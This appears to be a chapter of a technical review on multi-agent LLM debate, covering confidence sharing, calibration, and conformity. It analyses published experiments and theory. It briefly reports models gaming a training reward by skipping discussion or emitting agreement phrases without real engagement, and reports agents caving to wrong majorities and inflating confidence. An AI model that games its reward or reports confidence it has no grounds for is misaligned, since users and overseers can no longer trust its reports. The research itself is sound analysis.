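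## Whether exchanging confidence leads agents to better answers

The rules for pooling confidence apply to answers that agents have already given. In ReConcile, agents also see one another's confidence scores while they can still change their answers, which could lead the wrong agents to adopt the answers of the right ones. Its experiments were too small to show whether this helps. In theory, a discussion that only pools answers shouldn't make agents more accurate, but sharing confidence can do so under certain conditions.

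### Why counting answers changes nothing on average

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, model discussion as agents counting answers. For a question with one right and one wrong answer, an agent's belief consists of two counts, $a$ for the right answer and $b$ for the wrong one, and the agent gives the right answer with probability $p = a/(a+b)$. After each round, it adds one to $a$ for every right answer it has read and one to $b$ for every wrong one, including its own answer.

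Suppose five identical agents start with $a = 3$ and $b = 2$, so $p = 0.6$. If $k$ of their five answers are right, each agent's new belief in the right answer is $(3+k)/10$. This can be as low as 0.3, if every answer was wrong, or as high as 0.8, if every answer was right. On average three of the five are right, so the average new belief is 6/10, the same as before. For $N$ agents,

$$\mathbb{E}[p_{\text{new}}] = \frac{a + Np}{a+b+N} = \frac{p(a+b) + Np}{a+b+N} = p.$$

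The same calculation applies to every later round. Some discussions move towards the correct answer and others away from it, and these movements cancel out on average. Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves like this a martingale.

The result is about a single agent's chance of being right, and a vote can still do better. In the example, the majority is right 68.3 percent of the time in round 0 and 66.7 percent after one round of discussion. Its accuracy falls slightly because the same five answers have shaped all five agents' beliefs, so the agents are more likely to be wrong together.

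The proof rests on three assumptions:

- The agents start with the same belief, and each one reads every answer.
- Every answer adds one count, whatever reasons come with it.
- Beliefs change only through these counts. Agents don't recheck their own work between rounds, and the order in which they read the answers makes no difference.

The proof doesn't need independent errors, because the expected number of right answers is $Np$ even if the errors are correlated. Mixing different models doesn't avoid the result either. If all the agents read all the answers and have equal total counts, the group's average belief stays the same, so the weaker agents can improve only if the stronger ones get worse.

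The second assumption is the hardest to accept. Under it, the agent that found the factorization 17 × 59 in the earlier example about 1,003 would have no more influence than an agent that had guessed. Discussion should do better than the theory predicts when agents can recognize a good argument, so it matters in practice how often they do.

### Discussion compared with voting

Choi and colleagues tested five copies of a small model on seven benchmarks. Each discussion ended in a majority vote. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

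| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Majority vote, no discussion | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Two rounds of discussion | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Five rounds of discussion | 70.5 | 67.6 |

With three copies of GPT-4 on four benchmarks, one round of discussion changed the vote's accuracy by at most a point.

The small models lost more accuracy than the theory can explain. Choi and colleagues describe the agents' average accuracy as essentially flat over five rounds, but Qwen's fell from 49.4 to 40.5 percent on formal logic. Their figures also seem to start after the first exchange, since a single Qwen agent got 81.4 percent on arithmetic and the first figure listed for the discussion is 54.0. If so, the figures leave out the largest drop. A more direct test supports the theory. Choi and colleagues replayed the next round of some formal logic discussions five times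 from the same point, and average accuracy changed by no more than 2.3 points.

They also found that whether discussion or voting does better can depend on how the software reads the agents' final answers. With Du and colleagues' method, Qwen scored 75.3 percent on GSM8K with discussion and 67.0 percent with voting. When agents were instructed to mark their final answer clearly, discussion scored 88.7 percent and voting 94.0 percent. Some of the early gains from discussion may therefore have come from answers that were easier for software to read.

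*From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026) found a similar balance in a system that labels how the parts of an argument relate to one another. Discussing every case improved 249 labels and made 236 worse. When the system's initial confidence margin was below 0.6, discussion improved 54 labels and made 41 worse. When the margin was above 0.8, 62 percent of the 49 changes made the label worse. The numbers are small, but on this evidence confidence may be useful for deciding which questions to discuss.

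To estimate how much agents could gain by favoring right answers, Choi and colleagues had any agent that gave the right answer keep it for the rest of the discussion. Qwen's average accuracy after five rounds rose from 70.8 to 82.9 percent. This method requires knowing the right answer and also preserves lucky guesses. Two practical substitutes, which favored the majority's answer instead, reached 75.2 and 75.8 percent. Both were below the 76.9 percent that Qwen got by voting without discussion.

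### Weighting each answer by its confidence

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, change the counting model so that each answer adds its confidence $w$, a number between 0 and 1, instead of 1. They conclude that if right answers have higher confidence on average than wrong ones, the expected belief in the right answer rises from round to round.

The example with five agents and a starting belief of 0.6 shows how this works.

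| Confidence of right answers | Confidence of wrong answers | Expected belief after one round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.55 |

In the first row, confidence makes no difference because it is the same for every answer. In the second row, a round with three right answers adds 2.7 to the right count and 1.0 to the wrong one, so the belief becomes 5.7/8.7, or 0.66. Averaging over all possible rounds gives 0.65.

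In the third row, the wrong agents are more confident than the right ones, so the expected belief falls. The next round will then tend to contain more wrong answers, which will again have the greater weight. A common misconception could easily produce this pattern, since agents that share it have no reason to report low confidence. Agents would do better on such questions if they ignored confidence.

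The proof has a small gap, because one step treats the average of a ratio as the ratio of two averages. Suppose right answers have a confidence of 1.0 half the time and 0.01 the other half, while wrong answers always have 0.5. Right answers are then slightly more confident on average, 0.505 against 0.5, yet the expected belief falls slightly below 0.60. This happens because a very confident answer also increases the total count, so doubling its confidence less than doubles its effect. The gap closes under a stronger condition, that right answers are at least as likely as wrong ones to exceed any given level of confidence, and more likely to exceed some levels.

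### Differences in confidence on the same question

For the theorem to apply, confidence has to distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. AUROC over a whole benchmark doesn't measure this. An agent could always report 0.9 on easy questions and 0.5 on hard ones, whichever answer it gives. Over many questions, its right answers would have higher confidence than its wrong ones, and a stopping threshold could use that difference. But if five copies discussed a hard question, they would all report 0.5, so their answers would have equal weight and the expected belief wouldn't change.

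Real agents can come close to this. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) studied teams of identical agents that reported confidence from 0 to 100. Depending on the model, between 78.5 and 95.6 percent of scores were exactly 100. In more than half of the Qwen and Ministral teams, every agent reported the same number. Qwen's average confidence was only 1.6 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

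Answers given with higher confidence can be less accurate. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), answers with confidence between 0.6 and 0.7 were right 62.9 percent of the time, but those at 0.9 or above were right only about 58 percent of the time. An agent that gave more weight to the most confident answers would be favoring the less accurate group.

### Pairs of people who share confidence

The idea of exchanging confidence comes partly from research on people. In *Optimally interacting minds* (2010), Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues showed pairs of volunteers two brief displays of striped patches. In one display, a single patch had slightly higher contrast than the others, and each person had to say which display contained it. If they disagreed, they talked until they settled on a joint answer.

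When the partners were about equally good at the task, their joint answers were more accurate than the better partner's, even when nobody told them which answers had been correct. The advantage disappeared when they could see each other's choices but couldn't talk, even though they learned the correct answer after every trial.

Bahrami and colleagues compared four models of what the partners might be sharing. The one that fitted all the results assumes that they share their confidence on each trial. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the partners' sensitivities, meaning how well each detects small differences in contrast, the model predicts a joint sensitivity of

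$$s_{\text{pair}} = \frac{s_1 + s_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

This formula follows if each person reports how strong the signal seemed relative to their own visual noise, and the pair adds the two reports. Two partners with a sensitivity of 1 reach 1.41 together. If one has a sensitivity of 1 and the other 0.3, they reach only 0.92, which is worse than the better partner alone. The weaker partner adds as much noise to the sum as an equal partner would, but much less signal. The pair outperforms its stronger member only if the weaker one has more than $\sqrt{2} - 1$, or about 41 percent, of the stronger one's sensitivity.

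To test this prediction, the researchers secretly added noise to one partner's display. These pairs no longer reliably outperformed their better member, and most of those below the 40 percent point did worse than that member.

Later experiments by Koriat, described in *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching*, showed a similar problem. When confidence is misleading, pairs still follow the more confident partner, which makes them less accurate than one person alone. *Does interaction matter?* compared conversation with a rule that takes the more confident partner's answer. The rule was just as accurate when the partners were equally reliable, but less accurate when they weren't. People who talked to each other also considered how credible the other's confidence was, but a language model that reads "confidence: 9" in a prompt has much less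 information for judging that.

### Training agents to report and use confidence

Zhu and colleagues therefore trained agents, using the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, both to report better confidence scores and to use the scores they read. In the first stage, each model learned to report confidence from 0 to 10, with a reward that penalized confident mistakes. On hard questions, this raised Qwen's AUROC from 0.58 to 0.75 and Llama's from 0.64 to 0.76, while accuracy changed by only about one point.

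In the second stage, the models practiced revising their answers after reading other agents' reasoning and scores. The reward depended on whether the new answer was right and how well its confidence matched the outcome. At first the models learned to ignore the other agents and write only a final answer. The researchers stopped this by also rewarding phrases such as "I agree" and "skeptical". The models went back to writing out their discussion, but a model can write such phrases without seriously considering the other agents' arguments.

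Five copies of each model then held five-round discussions, counting the first answers as round one. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, over six benchmarks covering mathematics, commonsense and science. The "varied" versions start from first answers chosen to be as different as possible.

| Method | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 71.4 | 65.4 |
| Ordinary discussion | 70.3 | 66.7 |
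| Majority vote | 74.3 | 68.4 |
| Varied discussion | 74.9 | 69.5 |
| Varied discussion, trained without the confidence reward | 74.0 | 70.0 |
| Discussion trained with confidence | 75.5 | 70.9 |
| Varied discussion trained with confidence | 76.0 | 70.8 |

Discussion trained with confidence beat the majority vote by 1.2 points for Qwen and 2.5 for Llama. It beat ordinary discussion by more, 5.2 and 4.2 points, but much of that gap exists because ordinary discussion was less accurate than the vote.

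The vote used untrained models, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of confidence. A fairer test compares the two varied discussions that included training, one with the confidence reward and one without it. The reward added 2.0 points for Qwen and 0.9 for Llama. Most of Qwen's gain came from GSM8K (3.9 points) and CommonsenseQA (5.2 points), both of which Zhu and colleagues used in training. On the two benchmarks new to the models, the reward added 0.8 and 0.1 points for Qwen, and 0.2 and 2.2 for Llama. Zhu and colleagues give no error bars, and differences this small could easily be noise. The experiments also don't include a majority vote among the trained models, which would show how much the discussion contributed.

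One sample discussion shows how an agent can reach the right answer without following the scores. The question asks for the phase of the Moon when it sets at noon, and the correct answer is third quarter. Two agents chose waning crescent, with confidence of 2 and 3 out of 10, two chose full moon, both with 3, and one chose third quarter, with 2. Full moon had the highest total, with 6 against 5 for waning crescent and 2 for third quarter. Yet one of the agents that had chosen full moon switched to third quarter, because it found the reasoning of the agent that chose third quarter the strongest. The counting model leaves out this kind of correction. The agent gave its new answer a confidence of 8, although it still wrote in its explanation that the case for a full moon was partly right.

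### More varied first answers

Zhu and colleagues sampled ten first answers and kept five that included as many different answers as possible. The share of questions with at least one correct answer among the five rose from 79 to 91 percent for Qwen and from 74 to 90 percent for Llama. This is partly because the method draws twice as many answers, so a vote over all ten would have been a fairer comparison.

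Final accuracy rose much less. Without training, discussion that started from varied answers scored higher than a vote over five answers by an average of 0.6 points for Qwen and 1.1 for Llama. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, it scored more than two points lower than the vote with both models. Once the agents had learned to use confidence, starting from varied answers added 0.5 points for Qwen and nothing for Llama. The improvement over voting in the last row of the table therefore comes mostly from the training.

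A possible reason is that selecting for variety removes information about how common each answer was. Suppose six of the ten samples give the right answer and the other four each give a different wrong one. The five most varied answers include the right one only once, so a clear majority becomes a five-way tie. The theoretical argument for variety assumes that more distinct answers never lower the chance of success, which is wrong in a case like this. In ordinary discussions, the variety of the first answers was also barely correlated with the gain from discussion (0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama).

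A separate experiment started the confidence-trained discussion from the first answers of an ordinary discussion, so both began with the same variety of answers. With Qwen, the trained agents corrected more wrong answers and kept more right ones. This is better evidence that training improved the exchange itself, though it doesn't separate the effect of the confidence reward from that of the rest of the training.

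### Showing agents calibrated scores

Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, corrected the models' confidence scores without changing the models. In their method, ConfMAD, GPT-4o mini discussed questions with either Llama-3.1-70B or Phi-4. The two agents gave their first answers, then took turns for two more rounds.

Before adding an agent's score to the other agent's prompt, the software replaced it with $\sigma(As + B)$, where $s$ is the raw score and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function that turns log-odds into a probability. The software fitted $A$ and $B$ for each model using 200 to 1,000 labelled questions per benchmark, a procedure called Platt scaling. If the agents disagreed at the end, the system took the more confident agent's answer, or chose at random when there were no confidence scores. The table shows accuracy in percent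 with self-reported confidence.

| Partner and benchmark | Better agent alone | Discussion without confidence | Discussion with calibrated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, BIGGSM (long calculations) | 62.8 | 62.1 | 65.5 |
| Llama, BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 71.8 | 73.0 | 76.7 |
| Llama, MMLU | 82.0 | 78.3 | 83.1 |
| Llama, MATH | 60.0 | 69.3 | 72.5 |
| Phi-4, BIGGSM | 76.0 | 69.3 | 73.0 |
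| Phi-4, BIG-Bench Hard | 71.8 | 73.8 | 78.1 |
| Phi-4, MMLU | 78.2 | 80.5 | 83.4 |
| Phi-4, MATH | 73.0 | 75.5 | 78.4 |

Exchanging confidence scores improved the results in every row of the table, by between 2.9 and 4.8 points. Choosing the more confident agent at the end explains little of this, because the individual agents' final answers improved by an average of 3.3 points, compared with 3.6 for the whole system. The agents therefore gave better answers after reading the scores.

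Part of this improvement may have come from the prompt, which told agents to pay special attention to the scores and look more carefully at answers with low confidence. Running the same prompt with the scores shuffled among the answers would have shown whether the scores themselves mattered. Calibrating each model separately also gives the agents information about which of them is generally better at the benchmark. Raw self-reports improved accuracy by an average of 2.4 points, so about two-thirds of the gain didn't depend on calibration.

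The clearest failures came from uncalibrated token probabilities. Lin and Hooi looked at disagreements between a right and a wrong agent and counted how often the right one had the higher confidence score. On MMLU with Phi-4, the right agent scored higher in 61 percent of cases in round 0 but only 27 percent in round 1, and final accuracy was 80.1 percent, slightly below the 80.5 percent without confidence scores. With Platt scaling, the right agent scored higher in 67 percent of cases in round 0 and 57 percent in round 1, and accuracy rose to 83.5 percent.

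Calibration can also lower accuracy. Another method replaces each score with the accuracy of its bin. On BIGGSM with Phi-4, it gave the wrong agent the higher score in all 26 such disagreements in round 1. Accuracy was 67.5 percent, compared with 70.8 percent with raw self-reports and 69.3 percent without confidence scores.

Every version of ConfMAD did worse on BIGGSM than Phi-4 did alone. Phi-4 scored 76.0 percent and GPT-4o mini 62.8 percent, the largest gap between partners on any of the benchmarks. This resembles what Bahrami and colleagues found when one partner was much weaker, although accuracy on word problems isn't directly comparable to visual sensitivity. In a smaller test with all three models in the discussion, sharing confidence still helped, but less than with two.

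### Whether agents use the scores they read

*DebUnc* (Yoffe, Amayuelas and Wang, 2024) tested how much agents respond to confidence by comparing an ordinary confidence signal with a perfect one. Three copies of Mistral-7B or Llama-3-8B answered each question and then revised their answers twice. The ordinary signal came from token entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads probability over possible next tokens, so lower entropy means higher confidence. The perfect signal gave right answers the highest confidence and wrong ones the lowest.

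The agents received this information in one of two ways. The first was a score from 1 to 10 in the prompt. The second was a change to the model's attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. The software increased the weights on responses from confident agents and reduced the weights on the others. This second method is close to the weighting in Zhu and colleagues' theorem, and it doesn't require the model to interpret a number. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

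| Confidence signal | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 63 |
| Token entropy, in the prompt | 54 | 63 |
| Token entropy, through attention | 55 | 64 |
| Perfect, in the prompt | 57 | 67 |
| Perfect, through attention | 67 | 72 |

Token entropy added at most two points, about the size of the uncertainty in the averages. It was a weak signal, with an AUROC of about 0.63 across the Mistral and Llama experiments combined. But even perfect scores added only four points when they appeared in the prompt, while the same information added 14 points for Mistral and 9 for Llama when it changed the models' attention. So the agents failed to use much of the information in the scores they were shown. They could not know that the scores were perfect, and a sensible reader might also hesitate to abandon an argument because of a single number.

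Users of closed models can't change attention, so they have to rely on scores in the prompt.

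## What discussion does to reported confidence

A stopping threshold treats a confidence of 0.95 the same in every round, so it relies on the second premise, that confidence still distinguishes right answers from wrong ones after discussion.

### Good and bad reasons for a rise

Suppose an agent answers "yes" to a yes/no question with a well-calibrated confidence of 0.7. It then reads that another calibrated agent independently answered "yes" with a confidence of 0.8. The odds multiply, (0.7/0.3) × (0.8/0.2) = 9.3, so the first agent should report 0.90. This rise is justified because the second agent's work is new evidence. A rise is also justified after a new argument, such as a multiplication the agent can check.

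In the next round the second agent answers "yes" again, for the same reasons. This gives the first agent no new evidence, so its confidence should stay at 0.90. If it counts the same answer a second time, its confidence will rise to 0.97, and each further round of repetition can raise it more.

Conformity means adopting an answer because others hold it, which isn't always a mistake. Suppose an agent answers "no" with confidence 0.7, then meets two agents that both answer "yes" with confidence 0.8. If all three worked independently, "yes" is 87 percent likely and the agent should switch. If the other two always make the same mistakes, their answers count as only one piece of evidence, and "yes" is 63 percent likely. Switching is still reasonable in that case, but a reported confidence of 0.95 would be too high.

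Discussion can make a stopping threshold less reliable even while it improves the answers, if it also raises agents' confidence in wrong answers. In an invented example, agents are right on 75 percent of questions before discussion, and they report confidence of at least 0.95 for 60 percent of their right answers and 20 percent of their wrong ones. A rule that stops at 0.95 would stop on half the questions and be right on 90 percent of those. Discussion then raises overall accuracy to 80 percent, but 95 percent of right answers and 80 percent of wrong ones now reach 0.95. The same rule now stops on 92 percent of the questions and is right on only 83 percent of those.

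How much new evidence a discussion contains depends partly on what the agents have to share. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, three GPT-5.5 agents used the same text to judge whether it supported a claim. They could point out details that others had overlooked, but none could bring in another source. Most of their second-round arguments were very close in meaning to what the group had already written. An agent's second-round confidence correlated strongly with its own earlier confidence (0.69) and hardly at all with whether it was right (0.10). Even so, AUROC rose slightly, from 0.535 to 0.606, so discussion doesn't always make confidence less informative.

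### Arguing an assigned side

The clearest evidence that confidence can rise without good reason comes from debates between models. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models argue for or against six policy proposals in 60 three-round debates. After each of its speeches, a model privately stated its chance of winning. Both sides wrote their opening speeches at the same time, so each gave its first estimate before reading anything by its opponent. They then repeated the experiment with two copies of the same model, and again with a prompt stating that each copy's chance of winning was exactly 50 percent.

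| Debaters | Average after opening, % | After rebuttal, % | After closing, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9 | 77.7 | 83.3 |
| Two copies of one model | 64.1 | 69.1 | 75.2 |
| Two copies, with a prompt that the odds were even | 50.0 | 55.8 | 57.1 |

Only one side can win, so accurate estimates of winning would average 50 percent across the two sides. In 61.7 percent of the debates between different models, both sides finished at 75 percent or higher. Stating the odds prevented this and lowered the opening average to exactly 50 percent, but the estimates still rose by 7 points during the debates.

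Part of the rise may come from when the estimates were collected. A model gave each estimate just after writing its own speech and before seeing its opponent's speech for that round, so the latest argument it had seen was always its own. When the prompt also asked the model to consider how its opponent could win, its confidence rose only from 67.0 to 70.1 percent.

Prasad and Nguyen had no reliable way to tell which debater had won. Their AI judges often disagreed with one another, and the side opposing the proposal won about 70 percent of the time. The two debaters' confidence in winning should average 50 percent whichever side has the advantage, so the finding of overconfidence still holds. But the study can't show whether the more confident debater was more likely to win.

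A debater has to keep its side, so a strong opposing argument should only lower its estimate, but an agent in ReConcile can adopt the better answer and may then have good reason to be more confident than before. Two agents can also both be accurate when they report 0.9 for the same answer, which is impossible for debaters on opposite sides. The 10-point rise among debaters is therefore a poor guide to how much confidence to expect in a cooperative discussion, where judging a rise requires knowing the right answers. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which had those answers to compare against, reports a rise of 10.5 points in discussions that ended with a wrong answer and 5.5 points in those that ended with the right one.

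### Ten copies of one model

An agent's confidence may also change because it answers again. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna separated this effect from that of reading other agents' responses. Ten copies of a small model answered each question and then revised their answers twice. In discussion, each copy read the answers, confidence scores and shortened reasoning of the other nine. In solitary revision, each copy received the same kind of prompt, but with only its own previous answer.

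GSM-Hard consists of GSM8K problems with large, unusual numbers, and MMLU-Hard consists of exam questions in subjects such as physics and accounting. The table shows the results after the last round, in percent. The gap is the average confidence in right answers minus the average confidence in wrong ones, in percentage points.

| Model and benchmark | Average confidence, discussion | Accuracy, discussion | Gap, discussion | Gap, solitary revision |
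|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 97.9 | 56.1 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-Hard | 98.1 | 14.4 | 1.9 | 5.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Hard | 89.3 | 36.9 | 7.4 | 9.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 95.1 | 59.9 | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU-Hard | 98.9 | 59.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Hard | 84.7 | 43.8 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

Ministral's result on GSM-Hard is the most extreme, with an average confidence of 98.1 percent when only 14.4 percent of the agents' answers were right. Discussion had little to do with the high confidence. In every row, average confidence after solitary revision was within 2 points of the figure after discussion. But discussion did reduce the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers in all six cases.

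The gap of 5.9 points can't be a simple difference between averages. After Ministral revised its answers alone, its confidence averaged 97.9 percent and its accuracy was 37.3 percent, so even if every right answer had scored 100, the gap would have been at most 3.4 points. Either the scores were averaged in some other way or the figure is wrong. A gap of 3.4 points would still be larger than the 1.9 points after discussion.

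Discussion consistently left confidence less informative than solitary revision did, but not always less informative than it had been in the agents' first answers. Before any exchange, the gap was 4.6 points for Ministral and 1.7 for Llama, though these figures are not broken down by benchmark. After discussion, Ministral's gap was smaller on both benchmarks, but Llama's had grown to 7.4 points on GSM-Hard.

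In the last round of discussion on GSM-Hard, Ministral agents that had the right answer abandoned it 70.0 percent of the time, and those with a wrong answer corrected it 10.7 percent of the time. If these rates continued, accuracy would settle where the two flows balance, at

$$\frac{0.107}{0.107 + 0.700} \approx 13\%,$$

which is close to the 14.4 percent observed. The other models were much more stable on this benchmark. Qwen abandoned 6.9 percent of its right answers and corrected 18.8 percent of its wrong ones, while the figures for Llama were 10.9 and 8.0 percent. A larger Qwen model, with 32 billion parameters, abandoned none of its right answers in the last round.

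Long prompts, rather than conformity, seem to have caused Ministral's collapse in accuracy. The agents agreed less after discussion, when 42.3 percent gave the most common answer, than after solitary revision, when 55.2 percent did. Reading reasoning about unrelated problems also made Ministral less accurate than revising alone. Its confidence nevertheless stayed at 98 percent.

Qwen's results on MMLU-Hard look more like conformity, since 90.1 percent of its agents ended up choosing the most common answer. Bertalanič and Fortuna also calculate that 85.5 percent adopted the majority's answer. But this second measure was still about 25 percent when agents read about unrelated questions, as expected from matching one of four options by chance. The measure therefore probably includes agents that had the majority's answer from the start, and can't show how many changed their answers because of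 the others.

### Conformity and second thoughts

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* measures conformity more carefully. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions, and the researchers followed up on 1,040 questions on which the copies disagreed. This gave 5,200 cases, one for each copy on each question. Each copy then answered again under three separate conditions, starting each time from its original answer. In one it saw only that answer, in another it also saw the other copies' answers, and in the third it saw their reasons too.

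When reconsidering alone, the agent changed its answer in 37.0 percent of cases and kept it in the other 3,277. In 960 of those 3,277 cases (29.3 percent), it switched to another agent's answer after seeing the others' answers without their reasons. The paper counts only these switches as conformity. In another 487 cases, the agent switched only after it also saw the reasons. The table shows what happened to the answers.

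| What the agent needed to see before it changed | Changes | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the others | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| The others' answers | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| The others' reasons | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |

Without the first condition, someone might have attributed to conformity all 2,436 changes that agents made after seeing the others' answers, about two and a half times the actual count. Even the 29.3 percent may be too high, because an agent that kept its answer once when working alone might have changed it on another try, so some of the apparent conformity could be chance. Prompt wording also matters. In a separate test on graduate science questions, GPT-4o changed 16.7 percent of its answers when the prompt said to "reconsider" and 8.8 percent when it said to answer again.

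Conformity corrected slightly more answers than it spoiled. An agent with a wrong answer can only move to the right one if another agent has it, and in about half the relevant cases none did. When the researchers allowed for this and compared agents with equal support, wrong agents moved to the right answer about 8 points more often than right agents moved to a wrong one, so the agents weren't following the others blindly.

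However, an agent usually gave up the right answer if no other agent shared it. There were 98 such agents among those that had kept their answers when reconsidering on their own. After seeing the other four answers, 68.4 percent of them switched to a wrong one, and after seeing the reasons as well, 95.9 percent did. When three others agreed with it, an agent with the right answer switched only about 6 percent of the time. Agent C in the earlier example, the only one to find that 17 × 59 = 1,003, would therefore probably switch to a wrong answer.

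High confidence did little to keep agents from conforming. In round 0, self-reported confidence averaged 99.45 percent for right answers and 97.20 percent for wrong ones. The gap was slightly larger for token-probability confidence (91.69 versus 87.14 percent), but those values were much more spread out. Agents that later conformed had an average initial self-reported confidence of 96.70 percent, compared with 97.37 percent for those that never changed their answers. The number of agents on each side predicted fairly well which correct agents would conform (AUROC 0.79). A set of measures that included confidence but not the number of agents on each side did no better than chance.

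Across all 4,900 questions, the agents' majority vote was right 77.35 percent of the time whether they had reconsidered alone or read one another's reasons, but reading the reasons used 57 percent more tokens.

*Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026) found something similar with seven models from seven companies judging whether code was correct. One round of discussion raised the share of unanimous verdicts from 39.5 to 95.2 percent, while accuracy changed by less than a percentage point. Letting each model reconsider alone produced 79.6 percent of this increase, and letting it reconsider after seeing only the others' verdicts produced 91.5 percent, so the models could agree without persuading one another. When Shu replaced the real verdicts with random ones, 89.5 percent of the resulting changes went towards the random majority.

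Before discussion, disagreement among these models was a useful warning of error. Their verdicts were right on 65.3 percent of the programs that split them four to three and on 85.5 percent of the rest. After three rounds, every remaining wrong verdict was unanimous. The unanimity figures cover only 291 of the 600 programs, because Shu had to drop any program for which a model gave an unreadable response. This removed most of the programs that had split the models, so the jump in unanimity on the full set might have been a different size.

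### Confident mistakes that discussion corrected

Discussion can also correct errors that agents were sure about. Vamosi and Forkert (2026), in *CRAwDAD*, paired two reasoning models, Qwen3-32B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, on 10,112 yes/no questions about cause and effect. One model, chosen at random, answered first, and the other looked for flaws in the answer but was free to agree. If it disagreed, the two exchanged up to two more responses.

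In one question, talent and effort both help students get into elite institutions, and the correlation between the two is −0.66 among those admitted. The models had to decide whether talent affects effort in this group. DeepSeek-R1 first answered "yes", citing the correlation. Qwen3 replied that admission itself creates the correlation, because a less talented student usually has to work harder to get in. DeepSeek-R1 then changed its answer to "no", which is correct. This change was justified because the argument was new and DeepSeek-R1 could check each step.

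Discussion raised accuracy from 78.0 to 87.5 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and from 84.2 to 89.4 percent for Qwen3. The weaker model was more accurate after discussion than the stronger one had been before it, so it can't simply have copied the stronger model's first answers. The gains were largest on the hardest questions, which asked what would have happened if something had been different.

On 577 questions (5.7 percent of the total), the first model gave a wrong answer with confidence above 0.9 and the discussion corrected it. A rule that accepted any first answer above that threshold would have kept all these errors. The net loss in accuracy would have been smaller, because the rule would also have kept some confident right answers that discussion overturned, but Vamosi and Forkert do not report a separate count of those.

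This is good evidence for letting agents talk, but it doesn't make their confidence scores any more trustworthy. The models were generally about as confident in their wrong first answers as in their right ones. A model usually became more confident after the other persuaded it, and its confidence didn't fall when it defended its answer against criticism. The prompt told the first model to be confident, which may have inflated its scores from the start. Vamosi and Forkert didn't test the method without that instruction.

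### A discussion designed to improve calibration

*Confidence Calibration and Rationalization for LLMs via Multi-Agent Deliberation* (Yang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) presents collaborative calibration, a discussion method designed mainly to produce better confidence scores.

1. Six agents, built on three different models, answer the question with different methods, such as writing a program or recalling background knowledge first. Each gives a confidence score.
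2. Six new agents, all copies of GPT-3.5, each receive one of these answers to defend. The more often an answer came up in the first step, the more agents defend it.
3. The agents rate one another's arguments, and another agent can check doubtful claims with a web search.
4. Each agent reads one argument for its answer and one against, along with their ratings and the number of agents on each side. It answers again and explains whether its confidence should change.
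5. A separate prompt asks for the final confidence score. The system takes a majority vote on the answer and averages the scores.

The fairest comparison is with a vote over six GPT-3.5 answers that also came with confidence scores. Lower is better for both measures.

| Benchmark | ECE, vote | ECE, discussion | Brier, vote | Brier, discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.657 | 0.086 | 0.620 | 0.213 |
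| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.055 | 0.070 | 0.050 | 0.062 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.053 | 0.035 | 0.094 | 0.129 |
| AmbigQA (ambiguous questions) | 0.052 | 0.026 | 0.098 | 0.126 |
| Date understanding | 0.092 | 0.055 | 0.162 | 0.130 |
| Business ethics | 0.141 | 0.132 | 0.201 | 0.203 |

Calibration error was lower with discussion on five of the six benchmarks. The large improvement on GSM8K is mostly due to a poor baseline, since another method without discussion had an error of 0.093. The Brier score got worse on four benchmarks, including SciQ and AmbigQA, where calibration error had improved. When calibration improves but the Brier score gets worse, either the answers have become less accurate or the confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones less well. Either would make a threshold less useful.

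Yang and colleagues also found that, on TriviaQA, both ECE and the Brier score were better after discussion than before. But the scores before discussion came from agents built on three models, and those afterwards came from copies of GPT-3.5, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of discussion. Some of the agents' explanations also show how repetition can affect confidence. One agent decided not to lower its confidence because all the others agreed with it, although they were copies of the same model.

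### Why the results differ

Some of the variation comes from the models. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9 percent of its answers on a second look alone, GPT-4o 37.0 percent and Qwen3-Plus 74.1 percent. Each model was tested on questions where its own copies had disagreed. The researchers then took 500 cases in which GPT-4o seemed likely to give in and showed all three models a wrong answer from one other agent. With no reasons attached, GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 64.4 percent of the time, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 20.0 percent and Qwen3-Plus 23.4 percent. Adding a plausible but false explanation raised these figures to 87.0, 37.2 and 54.4 percent. A threshold tested on one model could therefore work quite differently with another, and asking for reasons doesn't by itself protect a group from wrong answers.

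The tasks differ too. Vamosi and Forkert's questions include all the facts needed to derive the answer, so one model can show another exactly where it went wrong. That is harder with general knowledge questions, where an agent that doesn't know the answer may have little evidence except how many others agree. But checkable steps aren't enough, as Ministral's results on GSM-Hard show. The Ministral agents were small, had to explain themselves in four lines, and received nine other responses at once. Vamosi and Forkert's models were larger, reasoned at length, and dealt with one opponent at a time.

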